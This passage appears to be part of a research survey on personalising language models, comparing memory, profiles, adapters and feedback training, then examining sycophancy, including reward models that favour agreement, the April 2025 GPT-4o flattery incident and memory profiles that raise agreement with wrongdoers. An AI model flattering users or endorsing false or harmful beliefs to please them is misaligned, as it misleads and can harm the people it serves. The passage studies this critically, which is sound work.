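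Nora's diabetes could be lost at two of these stages. She mentioned it only in passing, so the extractor might not record it. Even if it did, BM25 would score the note "has diabetes" at zero for a question about a week of juice, because the two share no words. Embedding search would be more likely to find the note, but it also misses relevant material. In *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory*, Deng (2026) gave each of 50 invented users a 30-turn conversation history and retrieved the five best-matching passages for every question. The model answered only 35.3% of questions about facts that the history contained.

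### Shortening a profile for the task

Inserting the whole profile avoids retrieval errors but fills the prompt with irrelevant material. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference Adaptation for Large Language Model Personalization via Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, describe a system called AlignXada that rewrites the profile for each kind of task, such as work emails or film ratings. What it learns is a set of written instructions for doing the rewriting:

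1. A language model follows the current instructions to shorten the profiles in 20 examples from other users.
2. A second model answers those users' questions with the short profiles, and the system scores its answers against known responses.
3. A third model reads the scores and the worst failures, then revises the instructions.
4. After five rounds of revision, the system keeps the version that did best on a separate group of users.

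No model's parameters change, and the instructions serve every later user of that task, but they still depend on other people's data. In one set of trials, instructions built from batches of five examples gave a slightly worse average result than the full profile did, while batches of 20 improved it by 2.6 points.

Across 13 tasks and three models, the short profiles beat the full ones in 33 of 39 combinations. They raised scores by 3.82 points on average while keeping 22.8% of the text. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained 7 points, while the other two models gained little more than 2 each. The test favoured shortening because each profile deliberately merged the histories of two different people from two benchmarks, which added plenty of irrelevant material. When Liu and colleagues used each benchmark separately, the average gains were 1.30 and 1.69 points. These smaller gains are probably closer to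 what shortening a single person's profile would achieve.

BM25 retrieval from the same profiles did worse than inserting them whole, by an average of 3.46 points. On professional emails, it reduced DeepSeek's accuracy from 47% to 36%, while AlignXada raised it to 59%. Liu and colleagues suggest that retrieval breaks up preferences whose evidence is spread over several notes. They tested only this one simple search method, so a better retriever might narrow the gap.

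Their audit also shows that most of the missing information was lost when a model first summarised the user's history, and no later step can restore it. The resulting full profiles contained only 34.0% of the evidence that the questions needed. When a full profile did contain the evidence for a question, the shortened version kept it 83.3% of the time. The full profiles also supported 97.5% of the claims in the shortened ones, so shortening them introduced few unsupported claims.

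### Selecting only the relevant values

A profile of values raises the same problem, because a question about changing jobs doesn't involve everything a person cares about. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) uses profiles of 959 people in the United States who completed a 57-item questionnaire. The questionnaire measures 19 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as personal security, achievement and care for those close to you. Each score $u_v$ is relative to the person's own average, so a negative score means that the value matters less to that person than their values do on average.

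For each question, a language model rates how relevant every value is, with $r_v$ equal to 0, 0.5 or 1. The system then computes

$$s_v = u_v \cdot r_v$$

and names the two highest-scoring values in the prompt. It also lists up to two relevant values with negative scores, which the model should play down. Suppose Nora asks whether to leave a steady job for a riskier one, and that she scores 0.9 on personal security, 1.2 on caring for others and −0.6 on stimulation. If the relevance ratings are 1, 0.5 and 1, the products are 0.9, 0.6 and −0.6. The prompt would name security and care and play down stimulation, even though care is her highest value overall.

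Poole and Jahanbakhsh measured how well the order of values in an answer matched the order in the user's profile, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Selecting values gave 0.372, against 0.292 for inserting the full profile and 0.131 for no profile. Knowing the user's age, gender, politics and ethnicity gave 0.133, practically no improvement. A language model produced these ratings. When 51 people read a sample of the answers, they rated how strongly the two selected values were expressed at 4.62 out of 6, compared with 4.44 for answers written without a profile. This small difference doesn't show that people who held those values found the answers more useful. The method also starts from a long questionnaire, which Nora's 15 choices could not replace.

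### Adapters and overfitting

Some habits are hard to put into notes, such as the way a person writes her own emails. Training a few parameters on her text may capture them. The usual tool is a kind of adapter called LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It leaves a large matrix of model parameters $W$ frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ has eight columns and $A$ has eight rows, together they contain 65,536 numbers, and training changes only those. Sixty-four such pairs contain 4.19 million numbers, the size of the private adapter in a comparison by Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026), *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* At two bytes per number, each user's adapter takes up about 8 megabytes.

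Nora's adapter would have about 280,000 adjustable numbers for each of her comparisons. As with a reward model's 4,096 weights, a perfect fit to her choices would be no evidence that it had learned her preferences. Training can keep reducing the error on those 15 choices by using any accidental difference between the chosen and rejected answers, such as a phrase or a bulleted list, and the adapter would carry these accidents into later answers. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists this problem, called overfitting, among the main weaknesses of personal adapters. The standard safeguard is to hold back some of the data and stop training when accuracy on it falls. If the system held back five of Nora's choices, its estimate of accuracy would have a standard error of about 20 percentage points, which is too large to show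 when to stop.

A better remedy is to train fewer parameters for each user. Sui and colleagues trained a separate adapter for each user and measured how much of one person's adapter could be rebuilt from patterns in other people's. Thirty-two patterns, out of about 4,000 possible directions, captured 54% to 68% of the squared size of the adapter's change to the model, while random patterns captured less than 1%. Most of what a personal adapter contains is therefore common to many people. Their system, LINEUP, stores these common parts once, combines them according to the user's history and current question, and trains only eight parameters per person. It beat separate adapters and seven other methods on all 12 measures across six tasks.

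The same research also found that, on two tasks, differences between one person's requests accounted for 61% and 83% of the variation in which patterns helped. A fixed adapter, which treats all of Nora's questions alike, would miss most of that variation.

Other designs avoid training on the new user. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) describes one that summarises a person's history and feeds the summary to a hypernetwork, a network that outputs an adapter's parameters. The hypernetwork learned from earlier users, so Nora's adapter would reflect what people with similar summaries wanted. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026) compares such methods with one adapter trained on everybody. This is the right baseline, because a personal adapter that can't beat it isn't worth storing. Poole and Jahanbakhsh trained one adapter per value instead of one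 per user. Using these adapters with the selected values in the prompt raised the match with users' profiles from 0.372 to 0.522, but readers rated the logic of the answers slightly lower, at 3.88 out of 5 compared with 4.10 for the unpersonalised model.

### What adapters do to facts

An adapter trained on a user's history can produce false statements about that user. Deng trained one for each of his 50 invented users and asked about things they had never mentioned, such as a peanut allergy. Only 8.7% of the adapted model's answers stated that the subject had not come up, compared with 99.0% of the retrieval system's. Instructing the adapted model to admit when something had not come up raised its figure to 53.3%. A search that returns nothing relevant gives the model a sign that the fact is absent, and an adapter provides no such sign. The comparison somewhat favors retrieval, because a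 system that often fails to find facts will also do well on questions where there is nothing to find. Still, an invented allergy would be worse for Nora than a forgotten one, which she can mention again.

The adapters did better on style. They made users' later writing considerably easier for the model to predict, while retrieval barely helped, but this advantage disappeared when Deng repeated the test on a different model. Training on a small personal history also damaged more general skills. When asked for a product rating from 1 to 5, the adapted model broke the required format in about a fifth of its replies, often by giving a fraction such as "4/5".

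### Fast weights

Wang and colleagues designed P-TTT, or preference-aligned test-time training, to solve the problem they had found with labels. It uses fast weights, a small part of the model's parameters that the system adjusts as it reads a user's data. For comparison $i$, the model reads the two answers separately and represents each as a list of numbers, $k_i^+$ for the chosen answer and $k_i^-$ for the rejected one. It then updates a matrix $W$:

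$$W_i = W_{i-1} + \eta\, v\,(k_i^+)^{\top} - \eta\, v\,(k_i^-)^{\top}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $v$ is a direction that raises the reward score. The labels enter the formula as plus and minus signs, so a long prompt can't obscure them. The total change over all comparisons is $\eta v$ times the sum of the differences $k_i^+ - k_i^-$. A new answer's score rises to the extent that it resembles the chosen answers more than the rejected ones.

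Suppose each list has two numbers, one for brevity and one for formality. Nora first prefers (1, 0) to (0, 1), then (1, 1) to (0, 1). The differences are (1, −1) and (1, 0), which add up to (2, −1). A new answer that is short and informal, (1, 0), gains two units, while a long, formal one, (0, 1), loses one. If both preference labels were swapped, the short answer would lose two units and the long one would gain one.

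In the label-swapping test, P-TTT reversed 77.8% of its predictions, compared with 14.05% for models that read the examples in the prompt. Some of P-TTT's predictions stayed the same because the swap reverses only the personal contribution, not the shared score. The method should also overfit less than an adapter, because it takes one fixed step per comparison instead of training until it fits every choice.

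With four comparisons per user, P-TTT reached 75.4% accuracy on one dataset, compared with 53.3% for putting examples in the prompt. But that dataset has only two kinds of simulated user, one who values helpfulness and one who values honesty, and both were in the model's training data. With a more varied set of 120 simulated users, the figures were 61.3% and 51.1%. Nobody has shown that the method works as well on real people, whose choices are less consistent.

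### Learning from a user's replies

Users give feedback without comparing anything, for instance by complaining. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, turned replies into training data with a method called SDPO, for self-distillation policy optimization. After the user responds, the same model looks back at its previous answer and recalculates how probable each word would have been if it had known the reply in advance. The training signal for word $i$ is

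$$A_i = \log\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

where $x$ is the conversation up to the answer, $y_{<i}$ is the answer so far and $o$ is the user's reply. Suppose Nora writes "Shorter, please", and the first word of a long preamble had a probability of 0.20 without her reply and 0.05 with it. Then $A_i = \log 0.25$, or about −1.4, and training makes that opening less likely next time. If she changes the subject instead, the two probabilities are nearly equal and the model hardly changes.

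Kleine Buening and colleagues tested personalisation only on simulated users. For one who wanted concise, casual answers suitable for a beginner, the trained model's answers won more than 85% of comparisons with the original model's after 50 interactions, and more than 95% after 200. In another run, the simulated user switched to the opposite tastes after 250 interactions, and the model soon reversed what it had learned. In a third, the researchers introduced three compatible preferences in turn, for 500 interactions each, and the model kept the earlier ones as it learned the later ones.

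These simulated users responded to every answer and commented only on whether it suited their tastes, whereas Nora's 20 conversations may contain a handful of such remarks. The judge had instructions to ignore factual correctness, so the win rates don't measure whether the answers stayed accurate. In some tests, stating the user's preferences in a line of the prompt also worked about as well as training. If Nora can describe a preference in one sentence, a written note needs far fewer resources than a separate set of parameters.

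The method also cannot distinguish good feedback from bad. If Nora responds to a warning about her juice week with "stop lecturing me", training makes the warning less likely. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that users could steer a model toward unsafe behaviour this way and that further safeguards would be necessary.

### What the user can see and undo

Nora may care as much about how easily she can check and undo what the system has learned from her data as about its accuracy, and data protection law can require a company to delete that learned information. The table covers only her data. What the model learned from other people remains under all three approaches.

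| Approach | Data needed from the user | Inspectability | Ease of correction | Ease of deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past choices in the prompt | About four to nine comparisons in the tests | She can read the choices, but not what the model infers from them | Easy to change a label, though the model may not respond to it | Easy: remove the comparison from the store |
| Written profile or memory | One sentence if she states the preference; several conversations or a questionnaire if not | High: she can read the notes, if the product shows them | Easy: edit the sentence | Fairly easy: delete the note, and the conversation from which the system could write it again |
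| Personal parameters | Four comparisons for P-TTT, about 50 replies for SDPO, usually far more for a private adapter | Low: the numbers have no plain meaning | Hard: needs retraining or repeated contrary feedback | Easy to discard the whole set; removing one item usually means retraining, though P-TTT can quickly rebuild its weights from the remaining choices |

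## Whether people find personalised answers better

A developer can test personalisation by prediction, by automated judging or by asking the user, and success on one test doesn't guarantee success on another. In a prediction test, the system is given two finished answers and predicts which one Nora would pick. An automated judge is usually a language model that scores answers on Nora's behalf, using a description of her. The direct test is to show Nora a personalised answer and a generic one, without telling her which is which, and ask which she prefers. Most published results come from prediction or automated judges, because both are inexpensive. But a system could learn that Nora picks shorter answers and still write bad short ones. An automated judge might score an answer higher for opening with "Since you like to keep things brief", even if Nora finds the remark annoying.

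### Predicting a choice and writing an answer

Kang's evidence that unpersonalised methods often do as well comes from *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which compared seven personalised reward models with a shared one that ignored who the user was. On PRISM, the shared model predicted newcomers' choices with 77.9% accuracy, and the personalised ones ranged from 52.8% to 74.3%. That test used one comparison per newcomer. With all the held-out comparisons, the shared model's accuracy fell to 64.5% and the best personalised model's to 62.7%. Cai and colleagues found almost the same accuracy as that 64.5% for their own unpersonalised model. The result depends on the baseline, because a second shared model, which averaged its scores over the words of an answer, did worse than several personalised ones.

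Personalisation did clearly better on a dataset of choices between short summaries, where LoRe scored 82.6% and the shared model 73.7%. People in that dataset differed in one simple matter of style, and each new user had 100 comparisons, about seven times as many as in PRISM.

Rezk and colleagues then tested whether accurate prediction leads to better writing. They used reward-guided decoding, in which the reward model steers the language model word by word. At each step, the system takes the most probable next words and picks the word $v$ with the highest value of

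$$\log \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}) + \lambda\, r_u(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi$ is the language model's probability, $r_u$ is the user's reward for the text so far with $v$ added, and $\lambda$ sets how much the reward counts. The task was to write titles for researchers' abstracts. The table gives results for a seven-billion-parameter model. Word overlap compares each generated title with the author's own, on a scale from 0 to 100.

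| Method | Accuracy at picking the author's title | Share of its own titles it scored above unguided ones | Word overlap with the author's title |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | – | – | 45.5 |
| Shared reward model | 85.0% | 99.9% | 46.0 |
| GenARM, a shared model built for word-by-word guidance | 83.9% | 99.8% | 45.2 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 73.7% | 46.0 |
| PReF, modified to score single answers | 51.5% | 55.5% | 45.8 |
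| Author's past choices in the prompt | – | – | 47.4 |
| Most relevant past choices in the prompt | – | – | 48.9 |

The shared model was 19 points more accurate than LoRe at picking titles, but the titles generated with each were equally close to the authors' own. PReF picked titles no better than chance, and its generated titles were still slightly better than unguided ones, so the small gain from guidance probably had little to do with personalisation. Scores from the same reward model that guided the writing were even less informative, because they repeat that model's errors. GenARM rated nearly all its titles as improvements, although they were slightly further from the authors' own than unguided titles were.

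Simply putting an author's past choices in the prompt worked best, although it made the titles worse with the smallest model (half a billion parameters). The results are also limited because the rejected titles came from other papers on similar subjects, so a model could often find the right title by matching it to the abstract. This may be why the shared model did so well. Overlap also measures imitation, but an author might prefer a title she would never have thought of.

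### What an accuracy of 76% measures

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, tested whether reward models could recognise an answer that suits a particular user. Their benchmark has 2,830 questions, each from a different person, with a list of points that person wanted the answer to cover. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covered those points and another that avoided them. None of the 22 models scored above 76% in any of three subject areas. Gemini 3 Flash itself did best, scoring 72% to 76%, and five models trained for personalisation scored between 49% and 68%.

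The low scores are not surprising, because the models saw no information about the user in the main test. The 76% shows how well a model can do by judging general quality alone. Human raters gave the rejected answers between 4.3 and 4.6 out of 5 for helpfulness and the chosen ones about 4.9, so a judge could do better than chance by picking the answer that would be better for anyone. Gemini may also have had an advantage in judging text it had written.

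Giving the models a user's raw history lowered their accuracy. Accuracy recovered, and often exceeded the original score, when a separate model first turned the history into a list of the user's likely wishes. Ma and colleagues also argue that accuracy on their benchmark predicts which reward models will produce better answers, but they tested this with only six reward models. The rank correlation was 0.26 when each reward model picked the best of 16 answers and 0.37 when it was used to train a new model. With six models, chance alone often produces correlations of that size.

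### Real conversations and human judgments

Many tests of personalisation use invented users, whose conversations are tidier than real ones. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, used 550 conversations from 50 real users in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. They divided personalisation into three stages: extracting statements about the user (called attributes), selecting the attributes that matter for a new question, and writing the answer. Human annotators judged the results of each stage.

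At the extraction stage, annotators doubted or rejected attributes from real conversations 22 percentage points more often than attributes from synthetic ones. The most common fault, in 54% of the doubtful cases, was overgeneralisation, such as inferring "is learning French" from one request for a translation. In another 20%, the evidence was missing. In 16%, the model mistook details of the task for facts about the user. For example, it credited a user with five years of marketing experience because of a fictional cover letter. A system that treats Nora's juice week as a lasting habit would be overgeneralising.

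Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier on the annotators' verdicts to flag unsupported attributes, which the original model then revised. In a test on 250 attributes, the share that people accepted rose from 58% to above 90%. The classifier caught 93% of the bad attributes, though about four in ten of its flags were false alarms. The acceptance rate doesn't show how much useful information survived the revision, since people can more easily accept a vague attribute like "has asked about French" than a specific claim.

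For the selection stage, the researchers paired attributes with 41 new prompts. People thought about 20% of the attributes should affect the answer, while five language models marked 40% to 60% as relevant. One smaller model marked "the user is a creative individual" as relevant to a question about the difference between a mode and a scale in music. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.60 among the five models, 0.43 among people, and 0.30 between models and people. Adding more models as judges would not expose the error, because the models share it. Training the smaller model on human judgments raised the share of its selections that people accepted from 27% to 61%.

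At the writing stage, the five models received only attributes that people had already marked as relevant. Annotators compared each personalised answer with a generic one on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant no preference. The average was 3.18, and in 54.6% of cases they judged the personalised answer equal to or worse than the generic one. Automated judges gave higher scores, averaging from 3.41 to 4.02. Several of them scored answers higher for openings such as "Given your interest in machine learning", which made almost no difference to people's ratings.

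The annotators were three people recruited through Prolific, not the WildChat users, and the new prompts did not come from those users either. The annotators judged whether an answer suited a stranger described by a list. Nora might value a detail they find trivial, or dislike a remark they find harmless. WildChat also identifies users only by their internet address, so one "user" could be a whole household. The extraction errors are the firmest finding, because a single translation request is poor evidence that someone is learning French, no matter who judges it. The 54.6% figure is much weaker evidence about what users themselves would prefer.

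### When users judge their own answers

In the PReF and FSPO trials, people preferred answers tailored to them about two-thirds of the time, but neither trial included a model with the same general training and no personal data. *PRISM-X* (2026) included such a model. Its participants were 1.7 times as likely to rank a model fitted to them first as to rank the original model first. The figure was 1.6 for a model trained on many people's feedback but not fitted to the individual. The estimated difference between the two trained models was equivalent to roughly a 53–47 split and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In *PRISM-X*, most of the apparent benefit of personalisation came from better general training, which could also explain part of the gains in the two earlier trials.

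Describing the participant in the prompt cut the odds that people would choose the answer by about 20% relative to the generic model. Much of that drop arose because these answers were shorter, so it may be weak evidence about the effect of the personal content. Rezk and colleagues got better results from prompts, but theirs contained a writer's own choices of title. A model can copy those directly, whereas it has to infer what a person would want from a description of her.

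### Use over days and months

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) followed 992 people who discussed relationships with an assistant for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's assistant kept nothing between days, another's received summaries of earlier conversations, and a third's received a profile written from a long survey. People in the personalised groups clearly noticed the difference, but ratings of the assistant's usefulness, competence and closeness rose at about the same rate in all three groups. An earlier trial by Kirk and colleagues (2025), cited by Akbulut and colleagues, also found that access to past conversations did not make an assistant more appealing.

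These results are compatible with the positive trials. Each of the 992 participants used only one version, so nobody could compare a personalised answer with a generic one. The researchers designed the trial to detect differences of 0.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed smaller ones. The task also matters, because someone who asks for help with a strained friendship usually explains the friendship, and even an assistant without memory soon has most of the relevant facts.

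On the first day, people in both personalised groups were less willing to take the assistant's advice. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that an assistant can feel intrusive if it seems to know someone it has just met. This doesn't explain the result in the memory group, whose assistant had no earlier conversations to draw on yet. The assistants in the memory and survey groups had the same instructions about how to personalise, which the researchers acknowledge may have caused the difference.

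*MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026) tested memory over four months with 40 people who kept a diary by talking to a chatbot. The system randomly assigned each session one of seven kinds of memory. The chatbot answered 19.7% of standard recall questions correctly with only a summary of past conversations and 70.1% with every past conversation in the prompt, but satisfaction barely changed. Every version included the summary, so the trial shows only that memory beyond the summary added little to satisfaction.

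Users rarely called on that memory. Only 1.4% of their messages led to a detectable reference by either side to an earlier conversation. The chatbot also seldom used what it could recall. When one user planned to relax with music the chatbot had recommended, it wished the user calm and comfort without naming any of the music, though it could list the artists when asked directly. Across 72 moments when users referred to the past, the version with the full history answered 78.8% of direct questions about what they had referred to, but showed any memory of the subject in only 22% of its replies.

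When the chatbot picked up such a reference, users rated the session about half a standard deviation higher. This comparison covers only 48 sessions, and other differences between them could explain the result. When reminders were badly timed, which happened eight times, ratings were about half a standard deviation below users' usual level. Better models may help. Given only the summary, GPT-5.5 showed memory of the subject in 53% of the same moments, but Sumida and colleagues did not test whether users would have been happier with it.

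### Experiments in live products

A company can measure the benefit of memory by switching it on for a random half of its users. Few companies have published such experiments, and the makers of the large consumer assistants do not appear to have released one on personal memory that reports satisfaction, retention or task success. The closest public example is GitHub's (2026) test of memory in Copilot, its programming assistant. Developers merged 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memory and 83% when it did not. With memory, positive feedback on Copilot's code reviews rose from 75% to 77%.

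Copilot's memory holds factual notes about a codebase, and everyone working on that code shares them. Each note points to the lines of code that support it, and Copilot checks those lines before relying on the note. Nora's assistant can't check "prefers short answers" that way, because the only evidence is her own behaviour.

Merging is a fairly good measure of success in coding tasks because it shows that a developer thought the work was worth keeping, although faults may appear later. Advice and conversation seldom have an outcome that a company can count. Satisfaction ratings record how good an answer seemed at the time. Retention shows whether people come back, but an assistant that has spent a year learning about a user is also harder to leave, so the user might stay even if a competitor gave better answers.

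Companies can also measure use. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes live tests of how updates to a chat product affected the breadth and depth of engagement, though the tests did not cover personalisation. Breadth is the average share of periods in which people use the product, and depth is how much they use it, counting only those who use it at all. Depth could rise because the conversations are valuable, or because users need more attempts to get a usable answer. An assistant that praised Nora's juice week might also get a higher rating, a longer conversation and another visit the next day.

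## When fitting a user becomes sycophancy

An assistant that praised Nora's juice week would be sycophantic. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user when the assistant should correct or disagree with them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines it in nearly the same way, as inappropriate agreement with a claim, a preference or a person's view of themselves. Agreeing with a user is not wrong in itself, since users are often right.

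Nora knows best how long an answer she wants to read, so an assistant that keeps its answers short respects a preference. Her belief that juice clears toxins is a claim about the human body, and it is false no matter who holds it. One way to tell a preference from a factual belief is to imagine a different user asking the same question. A longer answer would be better for a user who liked detail, but the assistant should say the same thing about juice to a user who doesn't believe it clears toxins.

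Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Misleads*, count an error against personalisation when a model answers a question correctly without the user's history and wrongly with it. This measure misses questions that the model gets wrong either way, and it needs a known right answer. Researchers have found it harder to separate sycophancy from personalisation without one, and *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) notes that the distinction remains unclear.

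An assistant can also flatter users without agreeing with them. It could call Nora's plan wonderfully thorough and then explain that juice doesn't clear toxins. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) found that most excessive praise exaggerated the quality of users' contributions. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) argues that models' agreement with false claims and their flattery are separate behaviours, so reducing one may not reduce the other.

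### Moral claims and requests for encouragement

Suppose Nora tells her assistant that eating meat is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues give every claim one of seven labels, including "invalid", "contested" and "religious or value-based". For claims rooted in values or faith, they want the model to engage respectfully without endorsing or challenging them. An assistant that plans vegetarian meals for Nora meets that standard. It fails if it tells Nora she is right and tells her neighbour that eating meat is fine, because it endorses a view each time, and which view it endorses depends only on who asked.

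An honest answer to a contested claim describes the disagreement. But people who disagree about a moral question often also disagree about whether it is open at all, so somebody has to decide whether to label it contested. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also acknowledge that their scoring doesn't extend to questions of advice, taste or values that have no reference answer. The definition of sycophancy still applies to these questions, but nobody can measure it on them with the same confidence.

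A request for encouragement is easier. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) holds that warmth, politeness and empathy are not sycophantic unless they displace independent judgement or needed correction. If Nora has taken up swimming on her doctor's advice and wants encouragement, there is nothing to correct. If she wants encouragement on the third day of her juice week, giving it would endorse a plan that could harm her.

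Bhattacharjee and colleagues give the example of a parent whose child developed breathing problems after a landlord ignored mould for six months. The parent plans to use several fake accounts to ruin the landlord's ratings. The assistant should sympathise with the anger and support one honest review, but object to the fake accounts. A user's wish for support is a reason to be kind about the feeling, but it has no bearing on whether the plan is sound.

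Some cases remain unclear even to people who have thought hard about the definition. Three of the researchers judged whether 299 answers contained inappropriate agreement. After discussing their disagreements, they still split two to one on 28 answers.

### Why a few approvals fit two explanations

Suppose three of Nora's 15 comparisons were about diet, and each time she picked an answer that was shorter and left her beliefs alone. The two qualities tend to go together, because a correction takes extra sentences. In a factorised reward model, let $w_b$ be her weight for brevity and $w_a$ her weight for agreement. If the chosen answer was one unit higher on both, its lead was

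$$w_b \times 1 + w_a \times 1 = w_b + w_a$$

and these choices carry information only about the sum. Someone with weights of 1.2 for brevity and 0 for agreement picks the short, agreeable answer 77% of the time. So does someone with weights of 0 and 1.2. A thousand more comparisons of this kind would not separate them.

Nora's other 12 comparisons can show that she likes short answers when none of her beliefs are at stake, but they can't rule out that she also likes agreement. Even if the system knew exactly how much weight she gives to brevity, three comparisons would be too few to distinguish a strong preference for agreement from no preference.

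The most useful pair would be a short correction and a long answer that agrees with her. A person who cares only about brevity, with a weight of 1.2, picks the correction 77% of the time, and a person who cares only about agreement picks it 23% of the time. One choice shifts the odds between the two explanations by a factor of 3.3, and two consistent choices shift them by a factor of 11. But the system would have to write an answer endorsing a false belief and show it to somebody who holds that belief. That might be acceptable for a harmless error about film history, but not for one about Nora's diet.

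Nor would the result tell the system what to do. More data can settle what Nora likes, but it can't make the agreement appropriate.

### What other people's choices reward

Because it has so little evidence from Nora, the system estimates her taste for agreement mostly from other users. A common explanation of sycophancy is that people prefer agreement and reward models learn this from their choices. Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked for this preference in three collections of comparisons: HH, Community Alignment and Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between two models' answers. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

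| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

The preference is weak, and much of it is for justified agreement. For valid factual claims, the gap was about 14 points in HH and Chatbot Arena. For invalid claims about morals and relationships, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH and slightly negative in Community Alignment. People do not simply reward flattery, but Chatbot Arena voters did reward it in conversations about morals and relationships, where it can do harm.

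Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that if most claims in a dataset are valid, and so deserve agreement, a reward model may learn that agreement is good in general. This is the same as Nora's problem with brevity, but on a much larger scale.

Training can also magnify a weak preference. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses, among other methods, a system that writes $N$ candidate answers and returns the one with the highest reward. Suppose that only 10% of a model's answers endorse a user's false belief, and that the reward model scores those even slightly above otherwise equal answers. With 16 candidates, the chance that at least one endorses the belief is $1 - 0.9^{16}$, or 81%, and the system would then return an endorsing answer unless other differences between the answers outweighed that margin.

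Automated judges can also encourage sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 desirable qualities that judges seemed likely to confuse with agreement, then asked a language model to write scoring rules for them. The rules for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections even when the user was wrong. A small model trained to satisfy such rules agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% when the rules favoured the opposite qualities. With 20 randomly chosen qualities, the differences had no consistent direction.

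### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI produced a well-known case of sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. It released the update over two days, April 24 and 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By April 27, staff could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. The next day they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

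The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

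OpenAI's tests before release had not caught the problem. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the model based on the users' reactions. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback, which had made answers "overly supportive but disingenuous".

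OpenAI published no measurements with either account, so outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed. OpenAI also pooled feedback from many users rather than fitting the model to one person. Still, a personal assistant trained on Nora's own ratings would rely on the same kind of signal, with less data and perhaps no expert testers. OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user tests look good, and to give users more control over ChatGPT's personality.

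### What a profile does to the answer

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested the effect of memory with real conversations. Thirty-eight students at US colleges used a chatbot for two weeks, averaging about 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on 10 personal conflicts adapted from Reddit posts. Other Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong in all 10. An answer counted as agreement sycophancy if it didn't suggest that the person asking had done anything wrong.

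Each model answered under three conditions: without context, with a participant's conversations, and with a memory profile that a model had extracted from those conversations. The increases are in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Increase with conversations | Increase with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 12 | 45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | 2 | 33 |
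| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | 4 | 16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | 25 | no significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

Gemini sided with the wrongdoer in under a third of its answers without a memory profile and in roughly three-quarters with one. Yet a profile extracted from a conversation can't contain more about the user than the conversation did. The profile came with an instruction to personalise, and Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may matter more than the information the model has about the person. In support of this, unrelated synthetic conversations also raised sycophancy, by 15 points for Llama and 9 for Gemini, and how accurately a model had understood a participant's personality made no detectable difference. Much of the increase seems to have had little to do with fitting the individual user.

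Political explanations gave a different result. Jain and colleagues asked two models to explain a policy on each of 10 subjects, such as immigration or taxes, and participants rated how closely each explanation reflected their own views. Past conversations alone made no significant difference. But when a model could infer someone's politics very accurately, its explanations scored a quarter to half a point higher on a four-point scale than when it inferred nothing. Jain and colleagues call this perspective sycophancy, but concede that the point at which such mirroring becomes excessive is a question of values. An assistant can explain a tax policy that Nora would like without saying anything false, but she might not hear about other policies for a long time.

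The study used its own simple memory system because companies don't give researchers access to theirs. The conflicts in the study were not the participants' own. Its automated judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 81.5% of a sample of answers.

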